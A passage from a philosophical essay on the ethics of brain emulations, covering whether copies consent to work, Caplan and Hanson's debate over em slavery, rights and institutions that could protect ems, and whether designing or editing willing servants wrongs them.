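Some philosophers hold that a person survives as whoever is most closely continuous with them. But all 1,000 ems come from the same scan, so none is closer to Ana than the rest. Writing "the free one is Ana" into the contract wouldn't change that. On this view, Ana seems to have died and the firm has 1,000 new people.

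On Parfit's view, Ana has as much reason to care about each worker as about her own future, so the bargain is just as imprudent as before. It's less clear that she has the authority to bind the workers. Many parents care about their children's future as much as their own, but that doesn't give them the right to sell it.

We let people commit themselves to unpleasant things partly because the person who endures them usually also benefits. A medical student works terrible hours and later enjoys being a doctor. But after the scan, Ana's successors lead separate lives, so the 999 workers never enjoy the free em's money. This is a problem even if each of them really is Ana.

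The theory that most helps the firm comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Parfit discusses Lewis's claim that when a person is going to divide, two people are already present, sharing a body and thoughts until they separate. By the same reasoning, 1,000 people shared Ana's body when she signed the contract, so each worker did agree to it. But they agreed to a gamble, and none of them could have refused it separately, because they shared every thought. That looks like real consent to the scan. It doesn't settle whether the firm may hold the losers to the deal for ten years, since the firm couldn't hold an ordinary human to a contract that forbids quitting.

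### Remembering the agreement

The firm could reply that every worker remembers agreeing. Hanson told Fitch that an em that was started the day after its scan would have to be convinced that it was an emulation, because psychologically it was the human a day before. So the workers would remember making Ana's decision themselves, and her reasons would probably still seem good to them.

This is useful evidence about what the workers want, but it isn't enough to obligate them. Suppose Ana had borrowed $100,000 before the scan. All 1,000 ems remember taking out the loan, but it would be absurd for the bank to collect $100 million. Sandberg raised similar problems with Live Science, asking whether a contract applies to both people when one person becomes two, whether copies stay married, whether they share the guilt for old crimes, and how they divide the original's property. We can't answer these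 questions by looking at the copies' memories, because all the copies have the same ones.

Chalmers says it's natural to think that BioDave has a right to Dave's possessions and DigiDave doesn't, because only BioDave is Dave. If the firm denies the 999 workers any claim to Ana's house because they aren't Ana, it can't consistently hold them to her promise on the grounds that they are.

Consenting for my future self is different from consenting for an emulation. Neither the emulation nor the person who wakes up in my bed tomorrow has agreed to anything, but tomorrow's person will be my only successor, will inherit everything I have, and can usually change their mind. For example, a patient who agrees to an operation on Monday can refuse it on Tuesday.

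Firms could easily treat ems the same way. When a copy starts up, the firm could take about a minute to tell it which copy it is and ask whether it still wants the job. The copy would need a decent alternative, since a choice between work and erasure is hardly free, but retiring it at a very slow running speed would cost little. A firm that refused to ask would presumably be worried that the copy would say no. A firm that did ask would have a motive to scan only people whose copies would say yes, and it is harder to settle whether choosing workers this way undermines their consent.

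### The comparison with birth

Another reply is that nobody consents to being born. If creating someone without their permission is wrong, then every parent has done wrong, and few people believe that.

This is a good answer to anyone who objects to copying simply because the copy didn't ask to exist, but it excuses only the act of creation. Having a child doesn't entitle parents to ten years of the child's labour, and we expect them to look after the child and eventually let it go.

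Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, list several other ways a company that makes an emulation can differ from a couple having a baby. In their example, the company creates the emulation as a means to an end, not out of a plan to love it. The company can foresee that it will inflict harms that aren't mainly for the emulation's benefit. Having children is also an important part of a good life for many people, whereas a company has no life for the emulation to enrich. So someone can object to what the company does without thinking that people should stop having children.

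Parents also have to decide things for a baby for years because it can't speak for itself. A copy of an adult can speak for itself as soon as it starts running, so the firm has much less excuse for relying on someone else's consent.

The comparison favours copying in one respect, because parents know very little about what their future child will want, while Ana knows almost exactly what her copies will want. When a patient is unconscious, doctors often ask relatives what the patient would have chosen, and nobody could be better qualified to answer for a copy than its original. But a relative who stood to make a fortune from the operation would be a bad person to ask, and Ana is in that position if she expects to wake up as the free em.

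One way around this is to ask Ana whether she would sign if she knew she would be one of the workers. If she would, her consent is fairly good evidence of theirs. If she would sign only for the fee, her consent is almost no evidence that they accept the deal. The firm might argue that the deal didn't harm the workers, since they would otherwise never have existed (the non-identity problem). Even if that is true, it doesn't mean they agreed to the deal.

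### Scanning children

Ana was at least an adult. Hanson told Fitch that firms would first scan people at the peak of their careers, perhaps around 50, because customers would pay the most for them. But firms would soon want younger minds, flexible enough to adapt to the em world. After that, most ems would remember a short human childhood followed by a long life as an em. Since the first scans would probably be destructive, Hanson expects people in the em economy to ask the parents of "very young but very promising children" to let them be scanned destructively, for a chance at becoming successful emulations. He says this has "great potential for ethical conflict".

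Parents consent to dangerous procedures for their children's sake, such as heart surgery on a baby when the alternative is worse. But the children firms want to scan are healthy. Their parents would be agreeing to have them killed if the pessimistic view of survival is right. If the optimistic view is right, the parents would be sending them permanently into another world, where strangers might make any number of copies of them. No parent can know which view is right. Chalmers would hesitate to take this risk for himself, and taking it for a four-year-old is much worse.

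Hanson compares parents who hope their children will become ems to farmers two hundred years ago who sent their children to the city to learn industrial ways. If ems are going to run the world, a loving parent might well want their child to be one. But the farmer's child survived the move and could come home if it went badly. The firm also offers only a chance of success because, as Fitch notes, firms would raise many child ems and only a few would be widely copied.

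Suppose a scanned child grows up as an em, does well, and is grateful. This would matter somewhat, but it can't show that the human child survived, because the em would be just as grateful if it were a different person. We can also learn little from the gratitude of successful ems about how the others fared.

Parents could avoid nearly all of this by waiting. The child could decide at eighteen, and by then someone might have invented a scan that leaves the brain unharmed. Waiting would make the child less flexible and so less valuable as an em, but this is mainly a loss to the firm. It would be a loss to the child only if becoming an em were so good, and starting late so bad, that starting early was worth a serious risk of death. A parent would need very strong evidence to be justified in believing that.

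### Emulations that come out wrong

The first emulations of humans probably won't work properly. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans might lead to "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". In his 2014 paper, quoted by BioEdge, he argues that if it is wrong to pull the plug on a biological human in some condition, it is also wrong to do it to an emulation in that condition. Researchers could end up with many emulation "patients" who use a lot of resources, teach them nothing more about the technology, and have no realistic chance of a cure.

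According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg also warned in a talk that an emulation might have rights and yet have an existence "not worth experiencing", or be unable to express its wishes. Metzinger, quoted in the same article, argues that any ethics committee ought to refuse if scientists asked for funding to engineer infants with cognitive and emotional deficits in order to study their development. He thinks the first conscious machines could be much like those infants, with nobody on the committee to represent them.

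Bradley and Saad describe how this might happen with Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company builds in 2080. The company scans thousands of eager volunteers and sets many of Emma's parameters to averages across their brains. At first her processing is so incoherent that she can hardly be said to believe or want anything. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis, in which she plausibly has emotions and fragments of conscious thought. It takes another million years or so of trial and error to make her coherent, and the company deletes many versions of her along the way. The company then tests and corrects her goals, which takes about another ten million subjective years, or just under two calendar years.

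All the volunteers consented to their scans, but it's hard to see how any of them could have consented for Emma. She isn't a continuation of any one of them, so she isn't one of the people who signed on any of the theories of survival above. She doesn't remember agreeing either. By the time she can say clearly that she is happy to work, the company has spent millions of subjective years adjusting what she thinks. Bradley and Saad conclude that she hasn't freely consented to her work, and that the company plausibly also wronged both her, by creating her, and the many versions it destroyed.

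Emma is a deliberately stylised example, and Bradley and Saad say they aren't predicting how a typical emulation will be treated. She also isn't an em in Hanson's sense, because she is a blend of thousands of people. An early em made from a single volunteer would be in a somewhat better position, because the volunteer could consider the risk of waking up damaged and accept it. But it's unclear how far the volunteer could decide what happens next. If they left instructions to delete the em should it come out badly, this would be like an advance directive for medical care if the damaged em is the volunteer, but it would be ordering the death of a disabled stranger if the em is somebody else.

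Koene (2025) lists the discarding of imperfect emulations among the key ethical issues in developing a working one. Unlike doctors, researchers can pause a damaged em and keep the file until someone learns how to repair it. A paused em feels nothing and costs very little to store. This seems much better than deleting it or leaving it to run in distress, though if nobody ever restarts it, pausing it is about the same for the em as deletion. Researchers would also have to run each em for a while to find out what was wrong with it, and the volunteer can't know beforehand how long that will take or how bad it will be.

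An em in a state like psychosis may be unable to say that it wants to stop, as a human subject in a medical trial usually can. The developer has paid for the scan and wants the data, so it is a poor judge of when the tests should end. Chomanski argues that protecting vulnerable emulations is more a matter of designing institutions than of individual ethics, which seems right here. At the least, somebody outside the company should be able to watch the tests and pause the em.

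## Forced labour and ownership

If a firm asks each copy whether it wants the job, some will sometimes refuse. In the summer of 2016, Caplan and Hanson argued about whether firms would ask. Caplan expected most ems to be slaves in effect, while Hanson saw no good reason to expect that.

The argument began with the assurance in *The Age of Em* that even poor ems needn't suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or sudden death. Caplan asked at Econlib why their creators wouldn't threaten them with exactly these things to make them work harder. He later set out his reasoning in five steps, which go roughly like this:

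1. Most humans won't see ems as human, so the law won't protect them.
2. Humans will at first control which brains they copy and the conditions in which the copies wake up. Without moral or legal barriers they will follow their own interests, and slavery will be an option.
3. Morality and law aside, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that owners don't know how much each worker can do.
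4. Copying removes this ignorance. An owner can make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and then demand the same performance from all the others, on pain of torture.
5. Humans will keep this control, because treating ems well gets more expensive as the em economy grows, and ems chosen for docility won't rebel.

The third step is less obvious than the rest. An owner who threatens to execute every slave who produces less than the top tenth would have to kill 90% of them, most of whom were doing all they could. Owners who can't tell laziness from inability therefore do better to offer some rewards. But Caplan thinks that if all the slaves are copies of one worker, the owner will know how much to demand and will seldom have to carry out the threat.

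### Would people care about ems?

Caplan wrote at Econlib that people would treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, and closer to the way they treat video game characters. His evidence was *The Twilight Zone*, where attitudes change at once when somebody who looks human turns out to be a machine.

A survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, now gives better evidence than television of how Americans see artificial minds. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, report the answers of 1,232 adults in late 2021. Respondents rated how much moral concern they thought they should show for eleven kinds of AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. "Exact digital copies of human brains" averaged 3.33, and video game characters averaged 2.46. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which also draws on data from 2023,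 found that moral concern for the well-being of AIs had risen since 2021.

So Caplan seems to be wrong about video game characters. He may be closer to the truth about mammals, because respondents showed more consideration for animals than for sentient AIs in general. But nobody asked them to compare animals with brain copies.

His argument depends more on what the law would allow than on what people feel, and the survey supports it on that point. About 82% of those with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve protection from people who would enjoy hurting them. But only 37% supported giving them legal rights, and 80% agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans. Respondents also expected people to exploit future AIs for their labour. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin cite another survey, by Martínez and Winter, in which only about a third of Americans even leaned towards treating sentient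 AIs as legal persons.

Pauketat and colleagues found more support for banning the development of sentient AI than for banning its forced labour. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) also reports general opposition to mind uploading. Many people apparently want such beings not to exist, but that preference would not protect any that are created anyway.

These numbers are uncertain, partly because the questions about rights told people that the AIs were sentient, which Caplan expects people to deny about ems. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) notes that people may think sentience requires flesh and blood or a soul, and that their answers often depend on how researchers frame the question. The results also depend on who is surveyed. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the same questions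 to two groups in late 2024. Average concern across the eleven kinds of AI was 2.94 in a nationally representative sample and 2.51 among users of Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. That difference is about half the one between brain copies and video game characters.

Reporting on the 2023 round, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) warn that sentient AIs could end up like farmed animals, whose feelings people acknowledge but who lack the legal protection they need. This would be enough for Caplan's argument, which only requires that people leave forced labour legal, even if they feel sympathy for ems.

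### The first volunteers

Hanson replies to the second step that the first scans would destroy the brain. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that either the first people scanned see ems as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody kills them against their will. In *The Future of Slavery*, also on Overcoming Bias, he adds that these volunteers would come from a world that forbids slavery.

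This argument is persuasive about how the em era would begin, since a successful surgeon is unlikely to volunteer for torture. But a firm needs the surgeon's trust only until it has the file. After that, the firm could be sold, a thief could copy the file, or the law could change. Hanson grants that attitudes to slavery might change, and that if the law allowed it, copies of a single productive slave could fill a slave sector. One stolen backup could therefore undo the careful arrangements of every other volunteer.

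### Would threats work?

Hanson also doubted that pain would get good work out of people in complicated jobs. He wrote at Overcoming Bias that the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who aren't motivated by threats of pain. Caplan answered at Econlib (2016) that the research on motivation is about workers who can quit. He thinks terror is effective even in complex jobs when workers can't quit, and cites Stalin's top nuclear scientists, who feared for their lives and built the bomb quickly. He says Soviet and Nazi labour camps produced little because their main purpose was to crush enemies.

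Caplan is right that studies of people who can resign may tell us little about people who can't. But one weapons programme is weak evidence. Its scientists also had access to stolen American designs and had just lived through a German invasion, so it's hard to say how much fear contributed to their work.

In *Oarsman Pay Parable*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains why threats might fail to make people work harder. A boss who can watch every rower on a galley can whip the lazy ones, but one who sees only the ship's speed has to punish the whole crew. If the boss learns only when the ship arrived, wind and luck affect the arrival time so much that rowing harder hardly changes anyone's chance of a whipping, and even a very painful whip does little good.

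Most skilled work is hard to measure in this way. Suppose a firm tests a few dozen copies of Ana, the programmer from the earlier example, and learns that she can fix a certain kind of bug in forty minutes. It can then threaten any copy that takes an hour. But the next bug is different, and if a copy says it needs a day, the firm can't tell whether it is lying. If a resentful copy spots a security hole and keeps quiet, the firm may never find out. Hanson argues that copying reveals a worker's general ability, while most of what a boss needs to know is about the particular job.

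The firm could assign the same bug to several copies and compare their results, which no plantation owner could do. This would multiply the hardware bill, and copies started from the same backup would probably have similar ideas about what they could get away with.

Speed also makes supervision harder. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, pointed out that a human who checks on ordinary ems once a day leaves them alone for about three of their years, as long as the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago. The owner could use em overseers, but they would have to be willing to torture beings like themselves. Caplan notes that plantation owners picked overseers for their lack of sympathy, so an em owner could presumably find such overseers among ems.

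Slave owners may make more money than employers of free workers even if slaves produce less, because slaves can't bargain for higher wages by threatening to quit. Caplan stresses this, and it's his best economic point. How much an owner gains depends on how far free wages are above subsistence. If an em's hardware and energy cost $1 an hour and free ems earn $1.01, the owner of a slave saves a penny an hour, and a 1% drop in output cancels the gain. If free ems earn $4, which is about the most Hanson expects for most jobs, the owner saves $3 an hour and still gains unless output falls by at least three quarters.

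Most ems who earn well above subsistence would have scarce skills. They would be the most tempting to enslave, but their work would also be the hardest to supervise. Hanson's argument seems stronger than Caplan's for most jobs, but there could be many exceptions.

### What the history of slavery suggests

Hanson also argues that slavery was seldom the main form of labour, even where it was common. In *The Future of Slavery*, he reports that foragers kept no slaves, that slaves were about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South, and that about 0.3% of people are slaves today. Most slaves were captured in war, because raising slaves from birth usually took too long to be a worthwhile investment.

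*Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen, 2016) corrects several of these claims. Its author, the economic historian Bradley Hansen, wrote that he had "no idea what Em is" and addressed only the history. In the American South, slaves were at least 25% of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. Robin Hanson had written that white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies and that this part of the story was overrated. Hansen replied that nobody really knows the figure, and that as many as 10% of former slaves questioned by African-American interviewers said their father was white. He also knew of no historian who treats indentured servitude as equivalent to slavery, as Hanson seemed to.

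Hanson had suggested that Southern owners might have kept slaves, rather than turning them into debtors, because credit markets worked badly. Hansen pointed to research showing that these markets were well developed and helped people buy slaves. This matters for the forecast because Hanson counts better credit markets among the things that now discourage slavery.

With South Carolina at 57%, it's also hard to maintain that competition keeps slavery marginal. Ems would also remove one of the main obstacles to slavery that Hanson himself identifies, because a slave owner who wanted another trained adult could copy one instead of fighting a war or waiting twenty years.

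### Four ways to control a worker

Hanson's account of slavery is more useful than his statistics. He treats it as a set of property rights over a worker's pain, actions and income, and describes four ways of dividing them:

- Under **full control**, the owner holds all three, gives detailed orders, and uses pain to enforce them. Hanson's examples include rowing a galley and picking cotton.
- Under **mixed control**, the slave decides many of the details, rarely suffers pain, and keeps some income or status. This was more common for household slaves and in complex jobs, and some of these slaves eventually bought their freedom.
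- Under **debt**, the worker has to pay off a loan or hand over a share of their earnings, but mostly chooses where to live and work.
- Under **ransom**, the worker, or people close to them, buy the rights back, often with borrowed money.

A copy of Ana under full control would write whatever code the firm dictated and suffer if it was late. Under mixed control, it would organise its own work and perhaps keep a bonus. Under debt, it could work for anyone but would owe the firm part of its pay. Under ransom, other copies of Ana might buy it out and let it repay them.

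Hanson expects full control to be profitable in some parts of the em world. For typical jobs, he thinks "debt should be good enough", because slavery hurts motivation. He morally objects mainly to full control, and doesn't find the other arrangements strongly objectionable when people choose them freely.

But a new copy starts out owing money for its own creation, under terms that somebody else agreed to. Hanson himself says that most slavery today is some form of debt bondage. Whether a debt amounts to bondage depends on whether the debtor can realistically repay it, and an em earning near subsistence might be unable to. If an em costs $100 a year to run and earns $101, the interest on a debt of only $50 at 2% takes the whole surplus every year, so the debt never shrinks.

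### A forecast is not a defence

If Hanson's forecast is right and slavery is no more common among ems than the 0.3% rate among humans today, a population of a trillion ems would still include three billion slaves.

The other ems would be safe from torture mainly because torturing them wouldn't be profitable. This is weak protection, since someone might invent a better way to monitor workers that changes that. People usually think workers have a right not to be tortured, even when torture would be profitable. We can use Hanson's economics to predict how often owners would be tempted to torture ems, but not whether ems would have any protection when that happened.

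If Caplan's forecast is right, it would be a strong reason not to make ems until the law changed. It doesn't show that making them is wrong in itself, because people could make them under different laws. Caplan can call the outcome great only because he thinks ems feel nothing, and for anyone who thinks they feel, it would be among the worst things people have ever done.

### Working to stay switched on

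Suppose nobody threatens the em with pain, but it earns just enough to pay for its hardware. If it refuses to work, it will run out of money and stop running. Is its work voluntary?

Most humans have had to work to eat, but we don't usually call them slaves. One explanation of the difference comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, associated with Philip Pettit. On this view, being free means being safe from domination, which is another person's unchecked power. A slave whose kind master never gives an unwelcome order still isn't free, because the master could give one at any time.

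By this standard, low pay doesn't make an em unfree. If a poor em works for one company and can rent hardware from a hundred others, no single person can decide whether it continues to exist. But if its employer also owns the hardware, losing the job could mean losing its life. The em will know this whenever it thinks about complaining, even if the employer never says so.

A critic of markets might answer that a hundred employers who all offer the same terms are no better than one. The critic is partly right, because the em can choose its employer but still has to work. An em has more choice if it can survive without a job, and Hanson suggests that poor ems could run more slowly instead of falling into slavery. In the earlier example, an em that cost $100 a year could run at a thousandth of normal speed indefinitely on savings of $10. If it earns 5% more than its upkeep, it can save that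 in two years. It can then turn down any job and go on existing, though very slowly.

A spur that lasts an hour has no time to save money. Running it for that hour costs about a penny, and another penny, invested at the same 1%, would keep it running at a millionth of normal speed, which gives it roughly thirty seconds of experience a year. The extra penny is a tiny sum, but it doubles the cost of the spur. A firm that paid it while its competitors didn't would struggle to stay in business. So if we want spurs to be able to refuse work without dying, the law would have to make every firm pay.

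### Vulnerability as a problem of institutions

Chomanski makes the worry about power more precise, using a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if they lack something they need to flourish and can get it only from the other person, who is free to withhold it. Each of these conditions can be a matter of degree. For example, someone with many independent suppliers is less vulnerable than someone with one. An em on its employer's hardware is at the extreme, because it depends on the employer for its existence. Small children are almost as dependent, but they grow up, while an em could have an adult's mind and remain this dependent for its whole life.

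In Chomanski's thought experiment, a genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a child who will probably have a decent life. The genie will also implant a device that lets Balthasar change the child's personality or kill the child by pressing a button. Chomanski thinks Balthasar could accept if everyone in his world could be relied on to act justly, but that accepting would clearly be wrong if everyone were cruel. In the real world, whether he could accept depends on what would stop people like him from abusing the power.

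A strict republican would object even in the just world, since the child lives only as long as Balthasar chooses. But nobody expects em owners to be perfectly just, so both sides need to work out how to restrain them.

Chomanski is pessimistic about the obvious ways to protect ems. Interest groups might capture an agency that licensed em makers. Several studies of child protection investigations found no effect on children's wellbeing, so a similar service for ems might not help them. There is also little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the people in experiments. Sandberg proposes giving ems legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, perhaps with encryption. Chomanski replies that the enforcers would be as selfish and ignorant as the people they were meant to restrain. Voters could hold the enforcers to account, but they may not know or care enough to do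 it.

Chomanski's alternative is to make protecting ems profitable. Ems could pay competing agencies to guard them and switch to another if the service was bad. Or they could choose their citizenship, so that governments would compete for their taxes.

Ems near subsistence have almost nothing to spend on protection. An employer choosing between two copies of the same worker would also prefer the one that didn't ask for an extra 1% to pay for it. A clan with billions of members could perhaps buy protection for all of them cheaply. But a protection agency can't help an em if the em's owner blocks its messages, and it can't move the em elsewhere unless the law forces the owner to release it. So a market for protection would work only if ems already had some basic rights.

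Chomanski's doubts about enforcement also apply to the courts that would uphold the agencies' contracts. The laws that ended legal slavery did enormous good even though imperfect people enforced them. Chomanski allows that democratic oversight might work, and presents the agencies only as a sketch. Combining democratic oversight with the agencies seems better than relying on either alone.

### Rights that would answer the objection

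The most important right is the right to leave, which for an em means being able to quit and move to other hardware, with enough running time to find some. An em's resignation, unlike a human's, may still leave the firm with a copy of the worker. The firm could restart that morning's backup without telling it that the last copy quit. It could also present the same offer differently to each of a hundred copies and keep the one that accepts. The right to leave is therefore worth little unless ems also control their own backups and one copy's refusal counts against restarting others from the same file for the same job.

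The law would also have to ban pain as a means of discipline and cancel any debt that a copy didn't take on itself. An em that refuses work would need a guaranteed way to go on existing that no employer could take away, such as the slow retirement described above.

Somebody else would often have to enforce these rights, because a spur with an hour to live can't hire a lawyer. For emulated animals, Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This would suit spurs just as well, though Chomanski admits that the people suing would profit from abuse.

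An em with all these rights could still be very poor, which someone might reasonably object to. But it would no longer be a slave, because it could refuse an order and survive. The rights would have to bind every firm, or the firms that ignored them could charge less. The rights would also give firms a strong reason to look for workers who would never want to use them.

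## Workers chosen or shaped to want the work

Suppose a firm grants its ems all these rights and none of them ever uses one. Nobody threatens them, they owe no money, and they could leave at any time, but they stay because they love the job. It would be odd to call this slavery. Still, whether the firm has done anything wrong seems to depend on how it got workers who love the job so much.

An employer whose brain emulations (ems) want to do their work may have selected them by scanning only people who already loved it. It may have trained or edited an em with mixed feelings until those feelings were gone. Or it may start each copy from a backup of an enthusiastic em and stop it before the enthusiasm wears off.

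Selection doesn't change anyone, because the copies start with the original's character, whereas adjustment changes a person who already exists, at least if the em is running at the time. Running only the willing moments leaves every desire as it was, but it stops each copy before it can become someone who wants to leave. In a survey, workers at all three firms would report the same high job satisfaction.

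### Ruth and her 10,000 copies

Ruth is an actuary who works seventy hours a week and would do it unpaid. She also looks forward to lunch with her grown-up daughter every Sunday. A firm scans her brain without harming it and makes 10,000 copies.

In one version of the story, the firm does not alter the copies. They wake up delighted with the work, but they all miss the same daughter. If each of the 10,000 copies wanted a two-hour lunch with her every week, she would need 20,000 hours a week instead of the 168 she has. To a copy running at 1,000 times human speed, a one-minute phone call with her would feel like nearly seventeen hours.

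In the other version, the firm removes the copies' interest in family. If each copy would have lost three hours of work a week to missing her daughter, the firm gains 30,000 hours a week from the same hardware. The firm can also describe the change as a kindness, because the copies are no longer homesick.

The unadjusted copies may therefore be less happy than the adjusted ones, but they are still much easier to defend, even by the arguments of the philosopher who has done the most to defend willing servants.

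### A machine that makes people to order

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2011), in *Designing People to Serve*, imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic. It makes people out of metal or living cells, with whatever built-in likes and dislikes the customer chooses. One button makes a person who enjoys clean, folded laundry as much as humans enjoy a fine meal. Petersen argues, roughly, that it would be permissible to press it:

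1. It isn't wrong to make a person just like an ordinary human, since couples do this all the time.
2. It isn't wrong to make a person who enjoys mathematics or healthy food more than most people do. Parents already try to give their children such tastes.
3. Natural selection might one day produce humans who love helping others above all else, and it wouldn't be wrong to give birth to one.
4. The machine could make an exact duplicate of such a human, and the duplicate would be just as free.
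5. If a built-in love of helping or mathematics leaves a person free, so does an equally strong love of laundry.
6. So making someone who loves laundry, and letting them do it, doesn't wrong them by taking away their freedom.

Petersen holds that the laundry-lover is a person, so if it ever reasons its way out of loving laundry, nobody may force it to continue. If everyone gives up clothes, he thinks people ought to supply it with unnecessarily dirty ones. He also thinks it would be wrong to design someone who will predictably be miserable or who craves dangerous tasks. He admits to a lingering feeling that there is something "ethically fishy" about the idea, but gives it little weight because such feelings have been a terrible guide to judging those unlike ourselves.

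Petersen's earlier paper, *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), includes a condition that matters more for ems. He defends only servants designed "from scratch", who want to serve from the moment they exist. He considers it "uncontroversially wrong" to give an existing person servile desires that they would have objected to.

Ruth's copies begin with decades of memories and a daughter they love. If the firm trains that love out of them once they are running, it does what Petersen condemns. A firm that does not alter them hardly needs his defence, because nobody designed Ruth to love actuarial work.

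One of Petersen's replies also fails when the servant is an em. He considers the Aristotelian idea that humans flourish in a particular way, so that it is wrong to engineer them to live otherwise, and answers that robots have no natural way to be. That may be true of a laundry robot, but an em has a human mind and presumably flourishes as humans do. This puts the burden of proof on the firm in Ruth's case, though it doesn't settle the case, since some humans seem to flourish without caring much about family.

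### The maker's character

Chomanski objects that people who design servants can't help showing something like the vice of manipulativeness. Chomanski grants that the servants might be autonomous on some accounts, and that making them might do more good than harm. A familiar example of manipulation is a subliminal message so effective that people want the product without knowing why. In Chomanski's view, even building a servant with an 80% chance of choosing to serve would be manipulative.

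Petersen's best answer is probably that the charge of manipulation applies too widely. *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?* argues that the charge applies to many kinds of artificial person besides servants, though it also discusses designs that avoid it. If it is manipulative to make someone who loves laundry, it seems just as manipulative to make someone who longs to cure cancer, and fewer people would object to that. A maker can also have a bad attitude without wronging the person they make. If a couple has a baby mainly to please the grandparents but brings the child up well, the child has little to complain about.

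The charge of manipulation looks weak against selection, since a firm that copies Ruth because she loves the work resembles an employer who hires the keenest applicant. It's much stronger against adjustment, because the person being changed already exists. Ruth's copy had reasons to care about its daughter, and the firm removed that care without giving the copy any reason to stop caring.

### Self-respect and the freedom to want something else

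In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) propose that anyone who makes beings with the moral status of humans should give them self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those their makers would prefer. They are especially worried about servants who would cheerfully die for their makers' benefit.

In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) discusses Klara, a robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara is as intelligent as a human and would gladly give her life to make a girl called Josie slightly better off. At the end of the book she stands in a junkyard, contentedly remembering her service. Nobody had to force her to serve, but Schwitzgebel calls her creation an atrocity because her makers gave her the intelligence to understand that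 she matters as much as Josie, but not the capacity to feel it. He imagines seeing a train full of passengers in a mirror, and thinks it would be strange to respect all of them except the one who turns out to be oneself.

He expects classical utilitarians to disagree, since a world full of delighted servants contains a lot of pleasure and very little suffering. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend that makers who can't tell which moral theory is right avoid anything that would be heinous under any reasonable theory with many thoughtful supporters. A firm that followed this advice wouldn't adjust Ruth's copies just because doing so would increase total pleasure.

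Petersen could reply that someone who loves laundry needn't think they matter less than the people who wear the clothes. Schwitzgebel reports that Petersen compares designed servants to human employees. If a human can reasonably decide to wash dishes for a living, why not make someone who will reach the same decision? Schwitzgebel answers that the human dishwasher had a long childhood in which to try out other values and perhaps reject what their parents wanted. Petersen thinks his servants could reason themselves out of their desires, but he admits this might be about as likely as humans reasoning themselves out of eating or sex. If so, a servant designed to love laundry would have little freedom to choose another life.

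An unadjusted copy of Ruth does better than the laundry-lover on this point. Ruth grew up, had the chance to want other things, and became an actuary anyway. She resembles a man Schwitzgebel describes, who has cleaned up the student cafeteria at his university since the 1980s, has never tried for a more prestigious job, and enjoys his part in the place. There is no obvious lack of self-respect in such a life. (Whether an em owes it to itself to want more is a question about living as one.)

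But the freedom to form values during one human childhood may not be enough for an em that works for centuries of subjective time. People change a great deal between twenty and sixty, and there is no reason to expect a copy of Ruth to stop changing. So ems must remain free to form new values after the scan, even if they had plenty of that freedom before it.

### Whose desires are they?

In *Against Willing Servitude*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) argues that creating willing servants damages their autonomy, or ability to govern themselves, partly because all of a pure servant's desires come from somebody else's. It wants to vacuum, for example, because a human wants a clean room. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. Even she presumably has some wishes of her own, unlike the servant.

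The other part is how the servant came to want the work. Bales borrows a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele about two graduate students. Ann is industrious and Beth isn't, until the dean hypnotises Beth and makes her Ann's psychological twin. The two women now have much the same desires, but it's natural to say that only Ann runs her own life. If so, two people can have identical minds without being equally free, which directly challenges Petersen's claim about the exact duplicate.

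Petersen has a good reply. The dean overwrote what Beth used to want, whereas the laundry-lover never wanted anything else. Petersen suspects that people are uneasy about designed servants partly because they confuse them with victims of brainwashing. To apply Beth's case to the laundry-lover, Bales must also claim that making someone to serve you disrespects their agency even if they had no earlier desires. Many people will find this plausible, but Beth's story doesn't establish it. Petersen can also say that his servant wants clean laundry for its own sake, rather than wanting whatever its owner wants.

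Bales and Petersen disagree about robot servants who come into existence wanting to serve, but they should mostly agree about Ruth, so the ethics of ems doesn't depend much on which of them is right. Bales assumes that the servants want nothing unrelated to their service, whereas Ruth's copies want many other things. Bales allows that serving people to some extent might not damage the autonomy of a being with many other desires, including ones it could give up. That sounds a lot like an unadjusted copy of Ruth, while an adjusted copy is in the same position as Beth.

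Bales also worries about anthropomorphising, since autonomy might matter only because of something unique to human psychology. This doubt is reasonable for an unfamiliar kind of AI, but not for a copy of a human mind.

Bales's argument partly applies to selection too. Bales thinks it damages autonomy to be a servant "as the core of why you exist", and the firm made 10,000 Ruths only because they would be useful. But Ruth already loved the work when the firm chose her. Farmers have often had children partly to help on the farm, and a child who can grow up and leave doesn't seem to lack autonomy because of its parents' reasons for having it.

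### How to remove a mother's interest in her daughter

If Hanson is right that engineers could make only limited tweaks to an em, they couldn't simply find Ruth's love of her daughter and delete it. They would probably have to use trial and error.

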